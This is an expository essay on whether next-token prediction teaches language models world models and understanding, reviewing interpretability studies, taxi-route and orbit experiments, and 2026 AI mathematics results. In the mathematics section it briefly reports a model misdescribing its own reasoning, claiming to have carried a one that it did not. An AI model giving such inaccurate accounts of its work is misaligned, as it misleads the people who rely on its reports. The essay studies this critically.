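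The researchers reported that the diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful ones captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The diagrams also take as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, without explaining why. The published examples are therefore good evidence that such mechanisms exist, but they don't show how much of Claude's behaviour works this way.

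### Counting characters to the end of a line

A later Anthropic study looked at one narrow task in much more detail. Many printed texts have lines of limited width, so a model predicting such a text has to predict the line breaks too. Suppose the earlier lines are at most 60 characters wide, the current line has 55 characters including the last space, and the next word is "kettle". Five places remain and the word needs six, so a line break comes first. A person can see this on the page, but a model can't read a token's length directly from its ID number.

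Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. It represents the running total as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions of its activity. The winding keeps neighbouring numbers such as 41 and 42 distinguishable, whereas a straight line would put them very close together. Giving each number its own dimension would take up too much room. The model represents the line width on a similar curve. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier tokens, rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two align when the line is nearly full. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

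When the researchers changed the model's count, its line breaks moved accordingly. This mechanism is the closest to a general procedure of those described here, because it measures a line, subtracts and compares. It also resembles the overlapping rules in Othello-GPT, because several heads each do part of the calculation with limited precision. The explanation covers most of the steps from counting to deciding whether to break the line, but only for this task.

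Line breaking is also better evidence against the co-occurrence objection than the maps are. The word "kettle" has the same static vector wherever it appears in a line, so that vector can't encode the number of characters so far. The model has to compute the count from the particular text. Karkada and colleagues, whose theory traces many curved representations to word counts, also cite line breaking as a case where a model uses such a curve in a computation.

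### What pretraining can take credit for

Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku are finished products, so they had post-training as well as pretraining. If a finished model plans a rhyme, it may have learned to do so by predicting text, or post-training may have strengthened a weaker ability because raters rewarded good poems. Tracing the mechanism can't settle which, because it shows how the model plans now but not when it learned to plan.

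The line-break result is easier to attribute to prediction. Old books and plain-text files contain many lines of fixed width, so predicting their line breaks directly lowers the loss, and it is hard to see why a rater would reward this skill. The case for the maps is stronger still, because Llama-2's base models had no post-training. Lepori and colleagues used the released intermediate versions of OLMo-2, an open model, to track how its distinctions between events formed during training. The model first separated inconceivable events from the rest, and it learned to tell improbable events from impossible ones last. To find out how much post-training contributed to the rhyme planning, researchers would need to run the same experiment on a Claude model before and after post-training.

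### Do larger models converge on the same picture?

If prediction pushes networks towards a model of the world, better predictors should have more accurate representations, and in the studies above they mostly do. For New York City, where the small Llama-2 model did especially badly, the R² rose from 0.22 at 7 billion parameters to 0.36 at 70 billion. Llama-2 also did better than Pythia at similar sizes. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because it had almost seven times as much training text. In the plausibility study, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave mixed results and larger ones were clearly better. These comparisons cover particular families of models that are now old, so they don't establish how accurate the representations will become.

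*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes the stronger claim that as networks improve, their representations become more alike, even when some learn from text and others from images. It proposes that this happens because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows of objects. Text and images would be two kinds of shadow cast by the same objects.

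Their main test used pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the other captions that a language model represents most similarly. If the two models represent the world in the same way, many of the listed captions should belong to the listed pictures. The overlap was larger for better language models, although they were trained only on text. But the highest score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

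Agreement between two language models is weaker support for the hypothesis, since they learn from much of the same text. Karkada and colleagues found the same circles and curves in simple word vectors and in large language models, and could derive them from how often words occur together. Two models can therefore represent the months similarly because they share these statistics, without either having a fuller model of the year. The overlap between text and images can't come from shared word counts, so it is better evidence that both kinds of network pick up structure in the world. But this overlap still concerns only which things are similar to each other. Two networks could both represent a kettle as more like a teapot than like a bicycle, even if neither could predict what happens to the water when someone tips the kettle over.

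## Can a model predict accurately without a coherent world model?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model can predict almost perfectly without a coherent world model. A world model is coherent if it meets two conditions. When two different histories lead to the same situation, the model should make the same predictions about what happens next. When they lead to different situations, its predictions should differ wherever the difference matters.

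Their simplest example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each of which can hold 1,000 discs. Players drop discs into any column that isn't full until there is no room left. A model that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 still predicts legal moves in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose columns at random, 1/7 is the correct probability until the first column fills up late in the game, so the model's loss is also close to the minimum.

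Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model must have the rules exactly right if its next-token predictions never allow an illegal move and never rule out a legal one. This guarantee can fail when the predictions are only nearly perfect, as the Connect Four example shows.

### A street map learned from taxi rides

For a more realistic test, Vafa and colleagues generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and then a compass direction for every move, such as N or NW. They trained separate transformers on the shortest routes, on "noisy" shortest routes (with the street lengths altered to imitate traffic), and on random walks. For new pairs of start and destination, 97% of the routes from the model trained on the shortest routes were as short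 as possible.

To test for coherence, the researchers chose two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether the model accepted the same continuations after both. The model counted as accepting a continuation if it gave every move in it a probability above 0.01. They also chose two routes to different intersections and looked at the continuations that were legal after only one of them. They measured how many of these the model accepted after that route and rejected after the other. Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's move with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

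| Training routes | Next move legal | Location readable by a probe | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The 100% scores for legal moves are rounded, and no model was perfect. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced by a detour, the shortest-path model's success rate fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes were about 40 tokens long, so roughly a third of the rides would have contained a detour, which suggests that almost any single detour made it fail. The random-walk model was much more robust. When the researchers replaced three quarters of its moves, it still completed 74% of rides if the replacements were random, and 51% if they were the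 legal moves it assigned the lowest probability.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route couldn't otherwise be explained. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, and the map drawn from these was much closer to the real map of Manhattan. They concluded that the model's errors could not be explained as occasional slips by a model that had the right map.

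They found a similar gap in GPT-4, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one possible arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues only 21% of the time.

### A good map, unreliably used

The reconstructed map depends entirely on the model's output, so it can't show whether the model's internal map is wrong or the map is correct but the model has the wrong location on it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal activity. For each intersection, they averaged the activity whenever the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting directions identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

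They then "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its current intersection and adding the one for an intersection next to the destination. In 200 test scenes, the model chose the correct move from the new location 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used the directions of random intersections. To test whether the model represents the streets between intersections, they inserted an intersection's direction, gave the model a move, and looked at which intersection's signal grew most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. The model also has a "goal compass" that represents the bearing of the destination. Removing it left the moves legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

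Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to overlap between the signals for different intersections, which occurs because the model stores more than 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions. When the signal for the taxi's true location weakens, noise can make another intersection's signal the strongest, and the model may then choose a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happens especially late in a ride when the destination is still far away. Such states make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the rides used to draw the map.

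The same problem affects the test of whether the model treats equivalent routes alike. In all 146 pairs of routes the researchers inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the model's activity indicated the correct intersection for both routes. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the routes fixed lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17. So for this model, the test mostly measures how difficult the rest of the ride is.

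When the researchers strengthened the signal for the true location after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with frequent adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the score for treating equivalent routes alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of the location is clearly part of the explanation, since the stronger signal removed about two thirds of the illegal rides, but it removed only about a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the shortfall on equivalent routes.

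The reply also doesn't work for the models trained on shortest paths. The shortest-path model had a working goal compass, but its internal map was poor. Only 13% of intersections could be identified with 90% accuracy, and teleportation worked more than half the time at only 15% of intersections. The model was very good at finding the shortest route but almost useless after a detour. It is therefore the best counterexample here to the idea that accurate prediction requires a coherent world model.

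### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, with each planet's position written as tokens. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

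They reasoned that a model that has learned a theory should be able to extrapolate from a few examples in the way the theory implies. So they fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it a little further on a new task. The new task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G·m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on 10,000 other solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even include the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every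 time.

The comparison gives that model information that the transformer could hardly have had. Heavy and light planets fall towards the sun at practically the same rate, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. The orbits therefore contain almost no information about a planet's own mass, which is needed to calculate the force on it. A network could compute every planet's acceleration exactly and still be unable to determine the force, so the strange formulas are weaker evidence than they appear.

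Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to measure. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the deeper layers discard speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass. They report that a linear readout of an unchanged network can recover the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.9, whereas evaluation by fine-tuning can reduce it to about 0.05. This is good evidence that a failure after fine-tuning doesn't prove the network lacked the information beforehand. But the linear readout, like any probe, doesn't show that the network uses force to predict orbits. It also doesn't answer the practical concern of Vafa and colleagues that a network which had learned mechanics should easily learn a new mechanics task.

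Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the training setup instead. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so it started with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, a linear probe on the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. They replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions in training, so that the network would learn to recover from its own small errors. The network then predicted orbits accurately, but it had learned Kepler's ellipses. With 100 past positions as input, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9).

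The results reversed when the network was given only two positions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. If the planet kept its present velocity, it would repeat its last step, so its next position would be 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁. The only correction needed is the acceleration times the square of the time step. Two positions don't reveal the shape of the ellipse without using the law of gravity, so the network has to calculate something very close to the force.

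Changing the training can therefore recover Newtonian structure, but it worked here only because the researchers knew which information to withhold. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, since fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. In this case, the description that explains less gave the lowest prediction error. Kepler's ellipses are still a model of the solar system, comparable to the orrery in Andreas's scale of maps and simulators, but they don't show what would happen if someone moved a planet or changed the law of gravity.

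### Which differences a predictor loses first

Vafa and colleagues also found that, when learning a new task, networks trained on Othello or on movement along a line tend to treat different states alike if the same next moves are legal in both. When the researchers fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained wrong discs but frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

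Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal moves have similar internal directions. During training, a smaller version of the model learned which moves were legal before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. Distinguishing between groups lowers the loss on the next move, while distinguishing between intersections in the same group mostly helps later in the ride. Beckmann and colleagues consider the grouping useful because confusing two intersections with the same legal moves does no immediate harm. But a network that learns only these groups can predict legal moves without having a map.

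### Learning a rule from its instances

The taxi and orbit experiments make it hard to separate the effects of the data, the network and the test. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built small worlds in which they could change one thing at a time. A typical world has 1,024 numbered states and a few actions, and each action assigns every state a next state. The numbers have no meaning, but the actions obey an exact rule. In one world, "right" always undoes "left", so if going left from state 7 leads to state 12, going right from 12 leads to 7.

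The researchers trained networks on 95% of the transitions, without telling them the rule, and tested them on the other 5%, all of which followed from the training transitions and the rule. Each training example was usually a path of two actions, such as starting at 7, going left to 12, and going left again to 530. Networks that were shown intermediate states had to predict 530 from "7, left, 12, left", while the others had to predict it from "7, left, left". Both groups learned from the same paths and had to predict the 12 after the first action, so they differed only in whether they received the 12 as input.

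Both kinds of network fitted the training transitions, but with visible intermediate states they did no better than chance on unseen transitions in worlds with inverse actions, worlds where the order of two actions doesn't matter, and worlds where one action has the same effect as two others in succession (as "grandparent" means "parent of a parent"). With hidden intermediate states, average accuracy on these three kinds of rule was 96%. Transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (a newer kind of network that also carries a summary forward) all showed this pattern.

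When the intermediate state is visible, a lookup table is enough. To predict 530 from "12, left", a network needs only one stored fact and can ignore the earlier part of the path. In a world with two actions, about 1,950 such facts give a perfect score, and none of them has to agree with any rule. When the intermediate state is hidden, the network has to compute an internal stand-in for state 12 and then apply the second action to it. This seems to encourage a representation that works as both the result of one step and the starting point for the next, though Detkov and Thomson did not look inside their networks to check.

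In 64% of their wrong answers, the networks trained with visible states also gave the result of a different action from the same state, as if the two actions were identical, although almost every training example contradicted this. The only rule these networks learned was the trivial one, in worlds where two actions were identical. Making the transformer 17 times larger, the world eight times larger or the training longer did not help. Even the largest network had only about 10 million parameters, so the result doesn't rule out an effect at much larger scales.

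Hiding the intermediate states did not get any network to learn a repeating cycle, such as a rule that doing the same action four times leads back to the start, even when the training paths were long enough to contain the whole cycle. Generalization was also slow. On the world with inverse actions, transformers had fitted all the training transitions after 1,200 steps but took about 16,000 to get half of the unseen ones right.

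Accuracy fell sharply when one inference depended on another. Suppose "forward" and "right" can be done in either order. If going forward from state 1 leads to 0, right from 0 leads to 2, and right from 1 leads to 3, then going forward from 3 must lead to 2. A network trained on the first three transitions can infer the fourth in one step. If one of those three was missing from its training data, it must infer that one first, which makes two steps. A transformer trained on paths of two actions got 95% of one-step inferences right, 49% of two-step, 15% of three-step and 5% of four-step. Training on paths of four actions raised two-step accuracy to 95%, but accuracy on the deepest inferences levelled off at around 20%.

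The order in which the transformers learned suggests real inference. They learned each depth later than the one before it, and only 3% of their correct answers on unseen transitions came before the network had the required intermediate answers right, compared with 11% when the researchers shuffled which transitions depended on which. The networks seem to have extended a rule gradually from what they had already learned, rather than finding it once and applying it everywhere.

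### The same facts in different words

Detkov and Thomson then tested language models with between 270 million and 4 billion parameters. They took family trees and similar relations from Wikidata, gave the people new names, and fine-tuned the models on sentences about them. One group of models was trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the other on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both groups were also trained on sentences stating single relations. They tested the models on facts that followed from the training sentences but weren't among them, such as who Dana's grandparent is.

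The models trained on text with the intermediate names averaged 1% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Those trained on the shorter phrasing scored 45% on inverse relations (such as successor and predecessor) and 73% on combined relations (such as grandparent). Both groups were trained by ordinary next-token prediction, and only the wording differed. The result therefore shows that what a model learns from next-token prediction depends on what the text leaves it to work out, not that next-token prediction prevents it from learning general rules.

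The 73% is less impressive because a model that has read "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" can answer correctly just by learning that "parent's parent" and "grandparent" mean the same thing. Removing such direct hints from one of the small worlds lowered accuracy with hidden states from 92% to 50%, still far above the zero that networks trained with visible states achieved. The models did not learn to get from "parent" to "child" with either phrasing when parents could have several children. In a small artificial family tree, a 10% chance of a second child lowered accuracy from 99% to 63%.

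The inverse test is closely related to the *reversal curse*, Lukas Berglund and colleagues' term for the failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A". A model that learns "Tom's parent is Mary" may be unable to say who Mary's child is. The loss for this sentence rewards predicting "Mary" after "Tom's parent is", but not predicting "Tom" after "Mary's child is". A perfect predictor of all text would need both, but a model can predict the sentences it has read without connecting the two directions. The failure concerns facts recalled from training, so it doesn't show that a model would fail to reverse a fact stated in its prompt.

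Ordinary text contains both kinds of phrasing. The proof about primes in which the minus sign appears before its justification hides the intermediate steps, while a textbook solution that writes out every line shows them. If the result carries over to pretraining, terse text may teach a model more than detailed text does about how facts relate, though it would also be harder to learn from. Nobody has tested this at the scale of a full pretraining run.

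### Learning from correct prefixes

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan describe a related problem in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. Under teacher forcing, a model learns to predict each token from the correct preceding text, which can reveal most of the answer.

Suppose a puzzle lists the connections in a maze where five corridors lead away from the entrance, each ten rooms long, and the task is to write out the route to an exit at the end of one of them. Choosing the right corridor requires looking ahead. But when the model predicts the third room in training, the text already contains the correct first two, so it only has to find the room connected to the second. It can predict the last nine rooms this way and guess the first. Its loss is ln 5 = 1.61 nats on the first room and close to zero on the others, which averages about 0.16 nats per token. When it writes a route itself,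 it chooses the wrong corridor four times out of five and then follows it without error to a dead end.

The shortcut also makes planning harder to learn. Once the model can predict the later rooms from the rooms before them, only predicting the first room requires it to look ahead. If those earlier rooms were hidden, it would have to choose the right corridor to predict any room. The same contrast appears in Detkov and Thomson's small worlds, where a visible intermediate state let a network treat each step separately.

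### Training on more than the next token

One proposed remedy is multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several future tokens from the same point. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, that this makes the model's internal states more similar for histories that share a future. Tests on maps with 100 locations confirmed this. For pairs of histories with different next tokens but the same token after that, the average similarity of internal states rose from about 0.05 with next-token training to at least 0.23 with two-token training.

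But two histories can share a future without being interchangeable. In a small example, one route goes from A through C to E, and another goes from B through D to E. Training a simple linear model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the step from A to D, which doesn't exist. Since C and D both lead to E, learning to predict E reinforces either one as the intermediate stop. To counter this, Zhong and colleagues also train the model to predict its own internal states at later steps. They report more legal routes and greater robustness, including on the Manhattan taxi rides.

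In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. A small extra network predicts the next state from the current state and the next token. If both predictions are perfect, the internal state must contain everything from the earlier text that helps predict the rest, because one can continue the text from that state alone by reading off the probabilities of the next token, choosing a token, calculating the next state and repeating.

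This closes a gap in the theory of belief states, since a transformer trained only on next tokens can always look back at the earlier text instead of keeping a summary. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a compact summary, because an internal state that stored the entire text would also satisfy it. Any compression must come from the limited size of the state and from the training process.

Beckmann and colleagues compared next-latent and next-token training on random walks through Manhattan, using two networks of the same size. A probe for the connections between intersections was right 95% of the time after next-latent training and 82% after next-token training. The difference in behaviour was much smaller, with detours succeeding 78.5% and 77.5% of the time, respectively. Changing the training routes had a far larger effect than changing the objective. Every network trained on random walks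 had a good internal map, while those trained on shortest or noisy shortest paths all had poor ones.

### Narrow data, small models and human maps

One could object that shortest paths are unusually narrow data. A taxi on a shortest path never turns back or recovers from a mistake, so the training routes don't show what to do after a detour. The amount of data matters less than its variety. The noisy shortest-path model had about 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path model and 14 times as much training text, but did no better on the coherence tests.

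This objection explains the failure, but it also implies that a model can predict narrow data well without a map. How far language models avoid the same failure depends on their training data. The internet is extremely varied overall, but parts of it resemble shortest paths. Published proofs, for example, mostly go straight to the conclusion and leave out failed attempts. A model could predict such proofs well and still be unable to recover from a wrong step of its own, unless it also learned from text or later training that includes mistakes.

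The size of the models is a more serious limit on these results. The taxi models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the language models that Detkov and Thomson tested had at most 4 billion, far fewer than today's leading systems have. GPT-4, which failed the seating test, is several generations old and had been through post-training. Larger size didn't help in the small worlds or with noisy shortest paths, and the smaller random-walk model lost its place less often than the large one, but those comparisons cover a limited range of sizes and very simple worlds. The results show that accurate prediction can occur without a coherent model, but not how often it does in a current system trained on a large part of human writing.

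The tests also compare a network with a perfect map, and none of these studies gave the tests to people. A driver in Manhattan can usually see the streets and correct a mistake at the next corner, but the taxi models had to keep track of their location from the directions alone, sometimes for 99 moves. A person reciting that many moves from memory would probably also lose their place, and a map drawn from their answers might contain a few impossible streets. This is a reasonable defence of the random-walk model, which has an accurate map but sometimes loses its place. It is less convincing for the shortest-path model, because a driver who knew the city would not be lost after a single detour.

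## Does solving hard mathematics show that a model understands it?

A system that can check its guesses doesn't need to predict the minus sign in 4p₁p₂…pₙ − 1. It can write a plus, find that this fails for the list 3 and 7, and change the sign. The finished proof looks the same as one by a mathematician who saw at once that only a minus would work. Current AI systems can reason at length before they answer, so their successes in mathematics are strong evidence of their ability but weaker evidence of how they reach their answers.

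### New theorems in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing open problems that an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, had found. The model produced the arguments, and people used it to prepare the manuscripts. It then translated every argument into Lean, whose kernel can check each step.

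On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger set of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof and that OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data. OpenAI had withdrawn three of them within a day, because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it, and had revised fourteen more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked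 at thirty manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant and one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

These figures don't give a success rate. A family can contain several results, OpenAI chose which ones were significant enough to publish, and it has not released the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Results on a fixed list of problems are easier to interpret. The research institute Epoch AI did a fixed-budget run on 68 problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, which produced solutions to 2 of them.

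### Proofs that experts graded

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues had experts mark the proofs that leading models wrote for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. Models have improved quickly since then, and mathematicians now use harder tests.

*First Proof* (2026) introduced ten problems that came from mathematicians' own research and whose proofs they had not published. The first round had no formal grading, but the organisers paid expert referees for the second, which *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of the second round's ten problems essentially right. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University got six or seven. It was built on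 the same ChatGPT model, but could draw on a "council" of other models when it was stuck.

In the third round, released in October 2026, five systems had 24 hours and one attempt. Referees scored each proof between −1 and 1, so a wrong proof could lose points, while a blank answer scored zero. A score of at least 0.5 counted as correct, which allowed for minor errors. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports 9 correct proofs for ProofCouncil, 7 for GPT-6 Astra, 4 for MerLean, 3 for a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, and none for an open-weight system. The first three could search the web. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed.

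*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests automatic proof checkers on 16 of the graded proofs from the second round. Three are correct, and the other 13 contain a total of 24 errors. The sample isn't representative, and the researchers had already discarded one system's proofs because they contained so many errors.

### What an original proof rules out

If nobody has proved a theorem before, a model can't have memorised its proof. But someone first has to check that the problem was open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, explained that this only meant he didn't know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

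A new theorem can also use ideas from earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting August results relied on recent work without properly citing it. One, on packing balls in high-dimensional space, used an argument from a 2016 paper. The other, which settled a well-known question about groups, combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-authored the 2019 paper, called the new result "creative and at the same time elementary".

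A model that builds a proof from borrowed ideas has to do more than recall them. To combine two papers correctly, it has to match their definitions and make sure the conclusion of one satisfies the assumptions of the other. Mathematicians do much of their work this way. Such proofs are therefore good evidence of one part of functional understanding, the ability to use a subject's structure to solve new problems.

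They are less informative about how the model chose its steps, because checking can make up for poor judgement. Suppose a proof needs 20 difficult steps, and a system guesses each one correctly a tenth of the time. If it guessed the whole proof in one go, it would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If it could test each step before going on, it would need about 10 attempts per step, or 200 in all. Real proofs are harder, because a step can be valid without helping to complete the proof. But a system with enough computing power can make many attempts. OpenAI ran thousands of agents in parallel for 88 hours to produce its disputed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

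OpenAI published only abridged summaries of the model's reasoning, and only for 10 of the 372 families in the October release. A model's account of its own reasoning can also be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had carried the one in an addition problem when it had not.

A correct proof also doesn't show that the model grasps why the theorem holds. Lean confirms that each step follows from the previous ones, but it doesn't test whether the author could say which assumption matters most or what would happen without it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the October paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Being able to explain a subject is part of functional understanding, so this counts somewhat against the model. But people who understand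 a subject can write badly, and answers to follow-up questions would be better evidence than a single manuscript.

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight". Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed, and that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI system's proof. This dispute is mainly about what people gain from a proof, and how much they gain doesn't show whether the proof's author understood it.

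### How much does reinforcement learning add?

Even a perfect record on open problems would not directly test whether predicting text teaches mathematics, because developers also train the leading systems by reinforcement learning and let them reason for a long time. In the second First Proof round, adding other models around the same core model raised the score by about two problems out of ten. The claim that prediction teaches mathematics depends on how much ability the core model already had after pretraining.

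Researchers usually measure this by letting a model try a problem k times and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with p = 0.02 looks almost useless on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts it succeeds 99.4% of the time.

Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The models solved more problems on the first attempt after reinforcement learning, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often solved more. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and can make it explore fewer alternatives.

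In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA came to the opposite conclusion. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it then solved some tasks that the starting model had failed at every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, so they weren't comparing their model with one that had only been pretrained. The starting model might also have solved those tasks on rare occasions if it had been given more attempts.

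The two sides partly disagree about what it means for an ability to be present. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a trivial sense every proof is already present after pretraining. But if the probability of a correct proof is one in a billion, nobody will find it by sampling. Raising that probability to one in ten creates a new ability in practice, even if no single step of the proof is new to the model. Both studies used models much smaller than today's leading systems.

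A more direct test would use a large model that has had no post-training. Researchers could give it expert proofs written after its training data ends, and measure the probability it assigns to the few tokens where the author made a real decision, such as the minus sign. The human solutions to future First Proof problems would work well, because they stay unpublished until the systems have submitted their answers.

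### Right definition, wrong example

Some of the best-known evidence against understanding comes from much easier questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks and colleagues argue that a few exam questions can test a person's grasp of a concept because people tend to misunderstand it in a limited number of ways. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that it understands. They call the resulting illusion of understanding a "potemkin", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

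Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise, write and edit examples of the concepts they had defined. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

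After giving a correct definition, the models failed about 40% of the time when they wrote or edited examples. The reported failure rate for recognising examples is 55%, but on a scale where 100% is the failure rate from guessing. Guessing gets half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, so the models answered a little over a quarter of them incorrectly.

This is strong evidence that those models could define a concept correctly without being able to use it. It is weaker evidence that people don't fail in the same way, because students also recite definitions they can't apply. The study assumes that people who define a concept correctly can use it, but it didn't test a comparison group. Some literary and psychological concepts also have unclear boundaries, and none of the seven models is current.

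### Euclid without Euclid's proofs

A more recent experiment suggests that newer models are much better at applying definitions, at least in mathematics. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. The models received the statement of each proposition and a list of the axioms, definitions and earlier propositions they could cite, but not Euclid's proof. An AI judge then compared each model's proof with the one in Thomas Heath's English translation.

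| Model | Same citations as Heath | Same route, different detail | Different route | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (average of three runs) | 21 | 311 | 124 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 28 | 403 | 34 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 295 | 161 | 0 |

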